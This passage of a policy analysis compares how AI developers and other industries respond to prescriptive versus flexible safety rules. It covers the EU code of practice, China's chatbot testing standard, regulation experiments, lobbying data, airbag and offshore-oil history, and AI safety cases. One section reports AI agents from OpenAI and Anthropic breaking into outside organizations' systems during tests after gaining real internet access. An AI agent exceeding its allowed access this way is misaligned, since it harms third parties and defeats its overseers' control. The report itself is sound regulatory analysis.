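Most of the largest Western developers signed the EU's code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, although the two Chinese companies may be missing only because they do little business in Europe.

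Every signatory could have used its own methods but chose the detailed code. That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies resist prescriptive rules above all. It fits better with Kaplow's account, in which a company often prefers a rule it can read in advance to a vague duty that officials will interpret later. OpenAI also asked California to accept the code in place of the state's own rules.

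However, the EU made signing the easier option, so the signatures don't show that companies would have chosen the code if both options had been equally convenient. Signing was also fairly safe, because the Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they couldn't carry out every commitment immediately, and they can withdraw at any time.

Google and Microsoft both opposed outside testing before release, then signed a code that includes it. Perhaps the exceptions satisfied them, or their earlier complaints were partly a bargaining position. Google said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals but still criticized its likely effect on competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

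Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, describe a pattern in which companies say a rule is impossible to follow and then follow it. Google, for example, once said it couldn't handle Europeans' requests to remove search results about themselves, and now handles hundreds of thousands a year. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, who works for The Future Society, wanted a strict code, so they had reason to treat the objections as tactics. They also argue that some European officials had come to measure the code's success by how many big companies signed, so a company could win concessions by threatening not to sign.

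Meta's Kaplan said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code because it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). The complaint about scope has some merit, at least for outside evaluation. The complaint about uncertainty is odder, because a company that refuses the code must rely on the Act's much vaguer duties. Meta had already complained that the Commission's work on these models was stifling innovation (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

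Meta announced its opposition to signing five months before the final text existed, so the final wording probably didn't matter much to its decision. Its open models might explain the refusal, but Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models and signed. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest a political motive. The Trump administration opposed European digital regulation, and refusing to sign was an easy way for an American company to show support for the administration.

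xAI's choice is also awkward for the view that developers prefer disclosure. It accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety work and rejected the chapters on documentation and copyright, the two that bear most on what a company must reveal about its training data. Its lawsuit over California's training-data law fits the same pattern. xAI appears to mind revealing how it trains its models more than it minds managing their risks under a detailed code. It can't escape the subject by refusing to sign, though. The Commission says xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

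### The first test of enforcement

For the first year, the Commission could do little to a company that broke the rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 3% of a full year's revenue would be more than $1 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

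The first major cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. The agents had real internet access because a testing partner had misconfigured the test environment, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. European officials said both companies had notified the Commission, according to Tabu's *Comisia Europeană intervine după incidentele cu inteligența artificială. OpenAI și Anthropic, vizate*.

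The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on November 24. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since. It plans to open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which cites anonymous sources. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies.

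The legal dispute is about when the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market but not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules wouldn't be applied to testing itself, but the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, a company would have to control risks inside its own laboratories to be sure of avoiding a violation. This would reach much further into its work than a duty to publish a safety report.

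So far, the companies' known responses look cooperative. They reported the incidents and answered the questions, and neither has gone to court. But neither has faced a formal charge, and a company has little reason to sue over a request for information. Their reaction to a large fine or an order about internal testing would show much more about resistance than their signatures did.

The investigations could also make companies less candid. If companies that report their own accidents are the first to be penalized, others may interpret their reporting duties more narrowly. The Commission could reduce this risk by giving companies credit for prompt reports while still punishing poor safeguards.

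### Question banks and pass marks in China

China's main regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures of 2023, and a separate standard gives the details of testing. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier version of that standard as a supporting document for the measures. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must assess those services and file with the authorities before offering them to the public. Companies had completed the filing for more than 300 services by the end of 2024.

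The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of forbidden content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting violence, discriminating by age or revealing trade secrets. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

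An appendix describes how to check. The tester builds three question banks, updates them at least monthly, and draws random samples from them.

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses harmful requests | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
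| Whether the model answers legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Without the test of legitimate questions, a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive would do very well on the other two tests. The questions in this bank must cover topics such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model silent about politics.

The three tests don't take much labor. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each answer, checking 1,000 general answers and 600 refusals takes 80 hours, or about two weeks for one person. Other parts of the standard are more demanding. Companies must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also train and test data labelers, and assign labeling and reviewing to different people. No American frontier law goes into this much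 detail about how a company builds a model.

But the standard is less rigid than these numbers suggest. The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the question banks, sample sizes and the 95% and 5% thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard is formally a recommended one, but authorities use it in filing and evaluation, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. Under the definitions used for American bills, the 90% target is performance-based and the rules for building the tests are prescriptive.

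The standard also sets how many questions a test must have and what they must cover, but not the questions themselves. A company testing its own model can therefore write easy ones. The standard is also meant as a reference for officials and outside evaluators, who can use harder questions.

An average score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in a question bank are about gender discrimination. A model that answered all 50 unacceptably and the rest properly would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark. The standard requires enough questions on each risk to reveal such a weakness, but it doesn't set a separate pass mark for each risk.

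The standard comes close to making training to the test part of its method. One optional measure it suggests is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test again. This is sensible if the final test uses new questions, but if the company reuses the same ones, a high score may only show that the model has learned those answers. The required monthly updates help, but a company could comply by changing a few questions. None of this is evidence that a particular company has cheated.

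### Why silence in China isn't consent

Chinese AI companies haven't fought these rules in public the way American companies fought SB 1047, and they have far fewer ways to do so. They can't fund candidates who promise to repeal a rule, and a company that campaigned against a test for subversive content could easily appear to want to publish such content. Suing the regulator that controls a company's access to the market would be very risky.

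Chinese developers can still seek changes privately. The organizations that drafted the standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. A company with a seat on the drafting group can ask for a lower threshold or move a requirement into an appendix without publishing a letter. Some items in the final version, such as storing safety data separately, are optional, but the document doesn't show who asked for that.

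The 2023 measures also became milder after public comment. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, issued in July, requires companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate, and it exempts organizations that develop a model but don't offer it to the Chinese public. Companies may have won these changes, or officials may have decided on their own that strict rules would slow the industry down. Either way, the rules that companies quietly accepted were easier to meet than the ones the government first proposed.

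Developers can also comply minimally. A company that expects weak enforcement has little reason to oppose a rule openly, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts how far the government can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

China's experience therefore can't show whether prescriptive rules provoke more resistance, only that companies can launch hundreds of services under a detailed testing regime. The tests mostly measure what a chatbot says, and none of the 31 risks explicitly covers helping with a biological weapon or a model escaping human control. A company that can pass a cheap test for forbidden content might still object to an expensive and uncertain test for catastrophic risk.

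The EU provides better evidence because many of the same companies responded to successive drafts and then chose whether to sign the code. They objected to fixed indicators and staffing rules, and kept objecting after the indicators were gone. Most eventually preferred a detailed code to a vague duty.

The Commission could still remove that choice. Nemitz and Oueslati note that it can give the code "general validity", which would make the code's measures the official way to judge compliance, even for companies that refused to sign. Meta would then have much the same risk-management duties as before, but less freedom in how to meet them. If it sued then, after quietly complying by its own methods, that would be unusually direct evidence that a developer objects to prescription itself.

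## What do experiments and lobbying studies show across many companies?

The evidence so far comes from a handful of companies reacting to one bill or code at a time, and each reaction has several possible explanations. Researchers have also studied hundreds of people or organizations at once, and some randomly assigned people to different rules, which removes many rival explanations. But they mostly studied people who don't build frontier models, and none compared a prescriptive rule with an equally strict rule of another type.

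### Control as a sign of distrust

People might resist control because they find it insulting, even if complying is a small burden. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested this with a game. One player, the agent, decided how much to do for another, the principal, who could first impose a minimum or leave the agent free. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those agents said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

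The effect on principals' earnings didn't rise or fall steadily as the minimum got stricter. To see how that can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten agents would give 30 units each if left free and four would give nothing, for an average of 18. A minimum of 5 makes the four give 5, but if the other six resent it and cut back to 10, the average falls to 8. A minimum of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20, however resentful the agents are.

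Later experiments found weaker effects. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and two colleagues repeated parts of the original experiment four times, with 476 students. Some agents again cut back, but usually not enough to cancel the principal's gain from the minimum. In another experiment, where the players also had an informal agreement, the damage disappeared when the minimum applied to both.

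If developers behave like the agents in the original game, a law requiring five safety tests could lead a company that was voluntarily running eight to drop three. But the game's minimum set how much work agents had to do, not how they did it, so it was closer to a performance-based rule than a prescriptive one. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect developers to resent binding rules in general, but no reason to expect them to resent prescriptive rules more than performance-based ones.

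Students are also poor stand-ins for frontier developers. A student in a laboratory plays alone for a small sum and can show annoyance only by giving less. A developer decides through executives, lawyers and investors, with billions of dollars at stake, and can try to change a rule before it takes effect. The principal in the game also chose to control one particular person, while a statute applies to every large developer and so is harder to take as an insult. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models was closer to the game than any of the state laws, because it targeted one company.

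### How managers reacted to different AI laws

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on AI regulation with 1,245 managers at US healthcare, retail and transportation businesses with at least 50 employees. A control group read a short text about AI that raised issues such as bias and safety but didn't mention regulation. Each of four other groups, of about 250 managers, read about one kind of law instead. All the managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the following year, from none to ten or more, and the average was 3.4.

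| What the managers read about | Type of rule | Effect on planned uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill | Disclosure | Down about 16% |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Mostly broad performance-based | Down slightly more, though the difference could be chance |
| California's consumer privacy law | Mainly disclosure | Down, but significant only with the full set of statistical controls |
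| Plans of their own industry's regulator | Mixed | No significant change |

These results seem to contradict the idea that companies mainly dislike prescriptive rules. Both a disclosure bill and a reminder of the existing duty to avoid negligence made managers less willing to use AI. Lee and colleagues think the reminder worked by making managers uncertain about how old laws apply to AI, which fits Kaplow's point that vague standards are costly to use.

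The results for the industry regulators are harder to interpret, because managers in that group read three different texts. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration planned to examine and approve AI products before they went on sale. Transportation managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation and would issue voluntary guidance. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably make them assess and disclose the effects of their AI systems. The group's average combines responses to a strict approval system, a promise of light regulation and a disclosure duty, so it can't show how managers feel about any one of them.

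The separate groups are small, with only about 105 managers reading about approval by the Food and Drug Administration and about 45 reading the transportation text. The overall effect of the regulator texts was also negative. It was smaller than the 16% drop and not statistically significant, but the two effects may not really differ. Among retail managers, all four texts reduced planned uses of AI by 23% to 28%, so those managers reacted about as strongly to a familiar regulator as to a new federal law.

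The managers' answers are also weak evidence of how frontier developers would respond to rules, because the managers were deciding whether to use AI, not how to build it. A retailer that dislikes an AI rule can use AI in fewer parts of its business, but a frontier developer can't stop making models without giving up its main product. The drop in planned uses came mostly from firms with less than $10 million in annual revenue, while the heavier duties in the state laws start at $500 million.

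The researchers didn't ask managers whether they would oppose any of these laws, so a drop in planned uses is at most similar to withholding a product. The managers took about seven minutes to answer and risked nothing by exaggerating. The team later published the study as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In a Brookings summary for general readers, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, they caution that they measured intentions and not behavior. They also suggest that regulation could slow innovation at companies that use AI while encouraging it at companies that produce it.

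Managers seemed to take the laws seriously. Those who read about the federal disclosure bill planned to put an extra 3 percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, taken mostly from staff training and software purchases. Reading any of the four kinds of text also made managers rate AI safety as more important. A company can therefore find a rule costly and still come to care more about the problem it addresses.

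### What businesses ask governments for

In 2020, before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public how important it was for the law to include each of six mandatory requirements. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyzed 505 replies from organizations in the EU, 201 of them from companies and business associations. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "very important", businesses gave the six requirements an average of 4.18, compared with 4.54 from academic institutions and 4.72 from nonprofit groups.

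Businesses wanted somewhat weaker rules than the other groups, but they still said they wanted rules. Technology companies and their associations averaged 4.06 and other businesses averaged 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The six requirements included keeping records, giving information about a system's purpose, making systems accurate and robust, and having clear liability and safety rules. These resemble different types of rule, but Tallberg and colleagues' main measure averages them. If one company scored three requirements 5 and the other three 3, and a second company did the reverse, both would average 4 despite having opposite preferences. Organizations scored each requirement separately, so the same data could show which ones businesses liked least. That would still be only a rough guide to which type of rule they oppose, because a requirement for "accurate"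 systems could become either a fixed test or a broad duty.

The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI industries. This could be because companies resist more when they have more money at stake, which would fit the predictions about cost and competition. It could equally be because nonprofit groups there have seen more of AI's harms and want stricter rules.

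Some organizations also explained their views in writing. The European arm of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". Digital Europe, another industry group, wanted to avoid burdensome requirements for companies that sell around the world. The first group opposed liability for outcomes and the second worried about cost, so neither was objecting to a required method. Tallberg and colleagues chose these comments as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

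Giving high scores did not commit businesses to anything, and they did so more than two years before ChatGPT was released. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had settled on its version of the law, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. The signatories may not have worked for the companies that answered in 2020, but the letter shows that it is easier to support a requirement in principle than in a nearly finished law.

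Companies give more of their reasoning in comments on American proposals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to find the evidence each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations also cited significantly more than businesses did.

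Businesses in general seem to offer less evidence than others do, though we might expect a company to offer some when it says that a required test doesn't work. A developer may know from its own experiments that a test is poor but have no published source to cite. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so a company may leave the legal arguments to an association and cite fewer sources in its own comment.

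Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies each comment supported, so their data can't show whether businesses objected more to one type of rule than another. Their sample also leaves out proposals that never led to a government response, so it would miss any that opponents persuaded an agency to drop quietly, and companies might have disliked those intensely.

Companies may fight rules hardest outside the public comment process. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A company with a serious objection therefore has good reason to raise it elsewhere as well, and probably earlier.

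Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about those other channels for a 2024 paper on corporate influence. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues get onto the political agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. These are the experts' beliefs, and they don't show how often each tactic works. But if the experts are right, a count of public objections would miss any rules that companies kept off the agenda.

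A more useful study would use comments and letters to record whether each company wanted to keep, soften or delete each requirement. Researchers have already linked positions to evidence in comments on federal tobacco rules. For AI rules, language models could probably do much of the reading, since they found citations fairly reliably in Tran and colleagues' tests. The study would still have to separate strictness from expense, which was difficult with SB 1047 because its strictest clauses were often also the most expensive.

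### What campaign and lobbying money can't show

Lobbying spending is a better measure than comments of how much a company cares, but it reveals less about what the company cares about.

The best-known political spending on AI has come from opposing sides of the industry. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it wanted a single national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic said it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger protections, and that it wanted export controls on AI chips.

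Both groups' stated aims mainly concerned which government should regulate AI and how strictly, rather than whether rules should prescribe methods or required results. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. A donor could have objected to the bill's audits, its early limits on releases, or simply its being a state law.

An individual's donations also don't always indicate a company's position. OpenAI supported Illinois's audit law, though someone who looked only at Brockman's donations would probably have predicted that it would oppose the law.

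Lobbying totals combine even more issues. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let it sell one type to approved Chinese customers. A tally of "AI lobbying" that included this campaign would combine it with efforts to weaken safety rules.

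Suppose one company spends $9 million lobbying on chip exports and $1 million fighting a required safety test, while another spends $1 million on exports and $3 million fighting the test. The first company spends two and a half times as much overall, but the second spends three times as much fighting the test.

Companies also spend more when lobbying might change the result. A company may ignore a strict bill that has no chance of passing and spend heavily against a milder one that is a few votes short. If researchers compared the two totals, they would conclude that the company objected more to the milder bill.

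It is also hard to infer a company's motives from its spending in favor of regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal but serving each extra customer costs little. They warn that leading companies may lobby strategically to keep out new ones. Anthropic's donation may reflect real concern about safety, but it can't rule out this motive on its own.

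### An experiment that could isolate a rule's form

No study has isolated the effect of a rule's form on frontier developers. To do that, researchers would need to change the form while keeping the rule's strictness, its cost and the government's power over releases the same.

A government agency could do this by drafting four versions of a requirement to test whether models help people make biological weapons. Two would name a test, and two would let developers choose a test and show that it is at least as good as the named one. Within each pair, one version would let officials hold a release for 30 days and the other would not. Outside experts would check that all four offered similar protection, and the agency would adjust the paperwork or fees so that each added about the same cost.

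The predictions about what causes resistance would then lead to different patterns of objections.

| Main cause of resistance | Named test, no hold | Own test, no hold | Named test, 30-day hold | Own test, 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptiveness | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Added cost | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Official power over releases | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
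| Effect on competitors | Varies by company | Varies by company | Varies by company | Varies by company |

Companies would need a reason to answer honestly. The agency could show each developer pairs of drafts and ask it to choose one from each pair in private. It could then pick one of all the developers' choices at random and apply that draft to everyone for a year. A company that pretended to prefer a draft might then have to follow it. Because the same draft would apply to everyone, no developer would get an easier rule than its rivals.

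The agency could also measure how much developers value control over their methods. It might start with two drafts that cost the same to follow, one naming a test and one letting developers use their own, and then raise the cost of the second by $1 million at a time. If a developer switched to the named test only when using its own cost $6 million more, it would value that control at between $5 million and $6 million. If it switched at the first increase, complaints about prescriptive rules would look much less serious.

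The costs would be hard to equalize because each developer knows its own costs better than the agency does. A developer might also accept a worse rule for one year if it thought its answers would influence permanent laws. Keeping individual answers confidential would reduce that problem, but the totals could still influence legislators.

The small number of companies is the hardest limit to overcome. If eight developers each tossed a coin to choose between a named test and their own, all eight would make the same choice less than 1% of the time. At least six would make the same choice about 29% of the time, so a six-to-two split would be weak evidence of a general preference. The agency could repeat the experiment with rules on cybersecurity and incident reporting to see whether each developer's preferences were consistent, but it would still be studying the same eight companies.

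## Did prescriptive rules meet more resistance in other industries?

Carmakers, food businesses and oil companies have dealt with several types of safety rule for decades, and on the whole their experience doesn't support the claim that companies resist prescriptive rules most. This is only a rough test, because the best-known cases tend to be the worst fights and disasters. American carmakers, for example, spent more than a decade fighting a standard that let them choose their own technology, but hardly fought the later law that required a specific one.

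### The war against the airbag

In 1967, the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required manual seat belts in new cars. Few people wore them, so the department turned to passive restraints, which work without the person having to do anything. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* explains that the 1977 version of the standard let carmakers use either airbags or automatic belts, which wrap around a person as the door closes. The standard was performance-based because it required cars to protect people in the front seats in a 30 mph frontal crash but let companies decide how. Carmakers didn't need government approval before selling a new car.

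*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes what followed in detail. Martin Albaum had been an insurance executive and a director of an institute that campaigned for airbags, and he doesn't claim to be neutral, but he relies heavily on the companies' own filings. In August 1977, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler all asked the department to reconsider and disputed its figures, including its estimate that airbags would cost $112 per car. General Motors put the cost at $193 and Ford at $235. Some members of Congress tried to strike down the standard, but the Senate voted 65–31 to keep it.

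The carmakers then found a cheaper way to comply. In 1977, the department expected 62% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 it expected 1%, because companies planned to put automatic belts in almost all the others. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and once detached, they would work much like ordinary seat belts. General Motors and Chrysler argued that people would therefore use them no more than manual belts, so the standard would achieve little. The Reagan administration accepted this argument and repealed the standard in October 1981.

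The car companies chose a weak way to comply and then cited its weakness as a reason to abolish the rule. Joan Claybrook, who had run the federal auto safety agency under President Carter, complained that they could defeat the standard by offering "the worst possible system".

The insurer State Farm sued, and the Supreme Court overturned the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag", as quoted in *Supreme Court Decision*, a column by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who had campaigned for airbags. According to the Justice Department's summary, the Court reasoned that if detachable belts were useless, the government should have considered requiring airbags or belts that people couldn't detach. The Court also found that the government had ignored people's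 inertia, since a detachable belt keeps working automatically until someone bothers to unhook it.

Cost better explains why the carmakers still wanted the standard repealed in 1981. General Motors said a prompt repeal would save it most of a $285 million investment in automatic belts. Opposition to airbags can't explain the companies' position that year, because they planned to install hardly any. It may explain their earlier resistance, when they may have seen the standard as an airbag mandate in effect. Albaum says that for most of this period "passive restraints" in practice meant airbags.

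Competition affected the automakers' positions on timing. In 1981, General Motors and Ford said the standard should apply to small cars before large ones, while Chrysler, which concentrated on small cars, said it couldn't be ready in time. But all three wanted the government to reconsider or drop the standard, so rivalry doesn't explain their shared opposition.

Some of the companies' objections were fair. In 1979, General Motors warned that airbags could hurt children sitting too close to them, and Claybrook called the problem "very narrow". In the 1990s, passenger airbags did injure and kill some children and small adults, and regulators had to develop standards for gentler airbags.

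### Why carmakers accepted an airbag mandate

In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole brought back the flexible standard over carmakers' objections. The government estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car, while manufacturers estimated $800. Dole's rule gave companies extra credit for using airbags during a four-year phase-in. It would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed strong enough laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers therefore had a good reason to campaign for these laws, which were prescriptive rules for drivers rather than for carmakers.

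Not enough states passed such laws, and the standard took full effect for 1990 models. By then, airbags attracted buyers. Chrysler ran television advertisements about two drivers who walked away from a head-on collision, and 27% of new cars that year had a driver's airbag. In 1991, Congress required airbags instead of letting carmakers choose among technologies.

| Rule | Type | Carmakers' response |
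|---|---|---|
| 1977 standard | Performance-based | Petitions, support for repeal, plans for detachable belts |
| 1984 standard | Performance-based, with extra credit for airbags | Pressed for repeal, then promoted belt laws |
| 1991 law | Prescriptive | Objected to a required technology, won more time |

The carmakers' association objected that the 1991 law required a specific technology instead of a level of performance, but it supported the law's aim, and Albaum reports little debate. The law added fairly little to what companies already planned, since buyers were demanding airbags. If the form of a rule mattered most, this law should still have met the most resistance of the three.

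The comparison isn't perfect, because carmakers in 1991 also had better technology and much more evidence that it saved lives. It is still strong evidence against the idea that companies will accept almost any rule that lets them choose the method. It is also some evidence against the view that companies mainly fear officials' power to block a product, because none of the three rules required officials to approve new cars.

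### Small businesses that wanted to be told what to do

Small food businesses had a different complaint about flexible rules. In Britain in the 1990s, they had to follow prescriptive hygiene rules, such as detailed requirements for washbasins. They also had a management-based duty to analyze the hazards in their own kitchens and decide how to control them.

In a 2005 article in *Law & Policy*, Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp compared how small British food businesses made decisions under both kinds of duty. They found that owners rarely worked out for themselves what the law required. Most waited for an inspector to visit, did what the inspector told them, and then believed they were complying. The hazard analysis depended on owners looking for problems between visits, which many didn't do.

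Related work suggests why. Yapp and Fairman found that small businesses lacked time and money, but also that many distrusted the law and the officials who enforced it, and weren't motivated to deal with it. *Reducing the burden of hazard analysis critical control point (HACCP)* (Taylor and Kane, 2005) found that small firms considered HACCP, the standard method for this kind of planning, difficult and time-consuming, with few if any benefits. With better tools and guidance from the researchers, a number of firms completed it, some of them quickly. Their first reaction therefore came partly from a lack of know-how.

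*Perceptions of the bureaucratic nightmare of HACCP* is based on a long interview with a small farm owner who had resisted HACCP planning, largely because it seemed bureaucratic. A single interview can't show how common that view was, but it shows that a management-based rule can feel as intrusive as a prescriptive one. A company that writes its own plan still has to do the work of planning, recording and reviewing.

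These studies measured compliance and attitudes, not lobbying. A café owner who prefers a checklist may never ask a legislator for one, so the studies can't show that small firms would have campaigned for prescriptive rules.

Frontier developers have much more in common with large companies than with small businesses. They have lawyers, safety researchers and policy staff, so they can use their expertise when a rule lets them choose the method. For a café owner, the same rule may just add the work of figuring out how to comply.

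But large developers also face questions that neither they nor the regulator can answer, such as how much testing is enough before releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon. Even a rich company may therefore want someone to specify what will count as compliance. This may help explain why so many large developers signed the EU's detailed code, and why trade groups complained that Illinois's audit law had no standards. Small AI companies might want detailed instructions too, but the American state laws exempt most of them.

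### After Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. British offshore rules then specified many safety measures in detail. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that a company could follow such rules without working out how its own platform might fail.

Since 1992, Britain has instead required operators to write a safety case for each installation. Operators choose their own methods, but they can't run an installation unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. Officials have more power under this system than they had under the old one, even though the rules are less prescriptive.

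The industry accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Operators had supported formal safety assessments during the inquiry, and they spent large sums on improvements before the new rules took effect. If companies mainly fear officials' power to stop their business, we would expect British operators to have fought the new rules hard.

There are other reasons why the companies might not have resisted. After 167 deaths, few would have wanted to campaign against a safety law. Existing platforms could also keep producing for several years while their operators prepared safety cases and officials reviewed them. And an oil field can't move to another country, which made it harder for companies to threaten to leave.

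American companies objected to a milder proposal. Before 2010, US offshore rules were largely prescriptive, and the industry had a voluntary program for managing safety. In 2009, the federal regulator proposed making part of that program mandatory. Companies would have had to analyze hazards, write operating procedures, maintain equipment and manage changes, all under their own plans. BP supported safety management in principle but told the regulator in September 2009 that it opposed such "extensive, prescriptive regulations". It said the voluntary programs were working well.

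The proposal was mainly management-based, so BP's objection is a good example of a company using "prescriptive" for a rule it didn't want. Seven months later, the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for almost three months.

The government made safety management plans mandatory that October, and issued separate, more prescriptive rules on cementing wells and testing the equipment that seals them in an emergency. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, set up a center to help companies run their safety programs. After the disaster, the industry became much more willing to work with a kind of rule it had recently opposed. It later fought a stricter and more detailed 2016 rule on well equipment, saying the government had badly underestimated the cost. The Trump administration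 relaxed that rule in 2019. The fight over the 2016 rule fits the predictions about prescriptiveness and cost equally well.

The quickest legal challenge was to a delay. In May 2010, the government ordered a six-month halt to new deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplies vessels to drilling companies, sued, and a federal judge blocked the order within weeks. The order kept companies from working rather than telling them how to drill, and a company with idle ships loses money every day. Hornbeck was in much the same position as a developer that has finished a model but doesn't have permission to release it.

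The British and American industries also differed in their tax rules, courts and regulators, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of safety cases. The change in American companies' attitude within a year is more informative, because they found a broadly similar kind of safety plan easier to accept after a catastrophe.

### Borrowing the safety case for AI

Buhl and colleagues took the idea of a safety case from industries such as offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation. An AI safety case would have to include the conditions under which its argument holds, and the reader is supposed to assume the model is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

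A safety case requires more than checking whether a developer followed its safety framework. Suppose the framework allows the release of a model that scores below 20% on a test of biological knowledge, and the model scores 15%. An auditor could confirm the score, but in a safety case the developer would also have to explain why a model that scores below 20% can't help someone make a weapon, even if that person improves the model after release.

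Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI suits this approach, largely for the reasons Schuett and colleagues give for starting with principles. They also suggest that regulators could start by only receiving safety cases, without the power to block a model, and add that power if the risks proved serious. Companies would probably resist the first stage less, but many would suspect that the second was coming.

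There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say that a poor safety case can give false confidence. Safety cases are also difficult to review, and it often costs a company less to show that it has followed a prescriptive rule.

Since the paper appeared in October 2024, some companies have adopted the idea in their own procedures. The UK AI Security Institute has published safety case templates, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. The EU's code comes closest to making this a legal duty, because developers that sign it must give officials a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. But developers can release a model before officials accept the report, whereas British regulators must accept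 an oil platform's safety case before it can operate. Nobody has yet tested how AI companies would respond to a requirement like that.

### Whether flexible rules work

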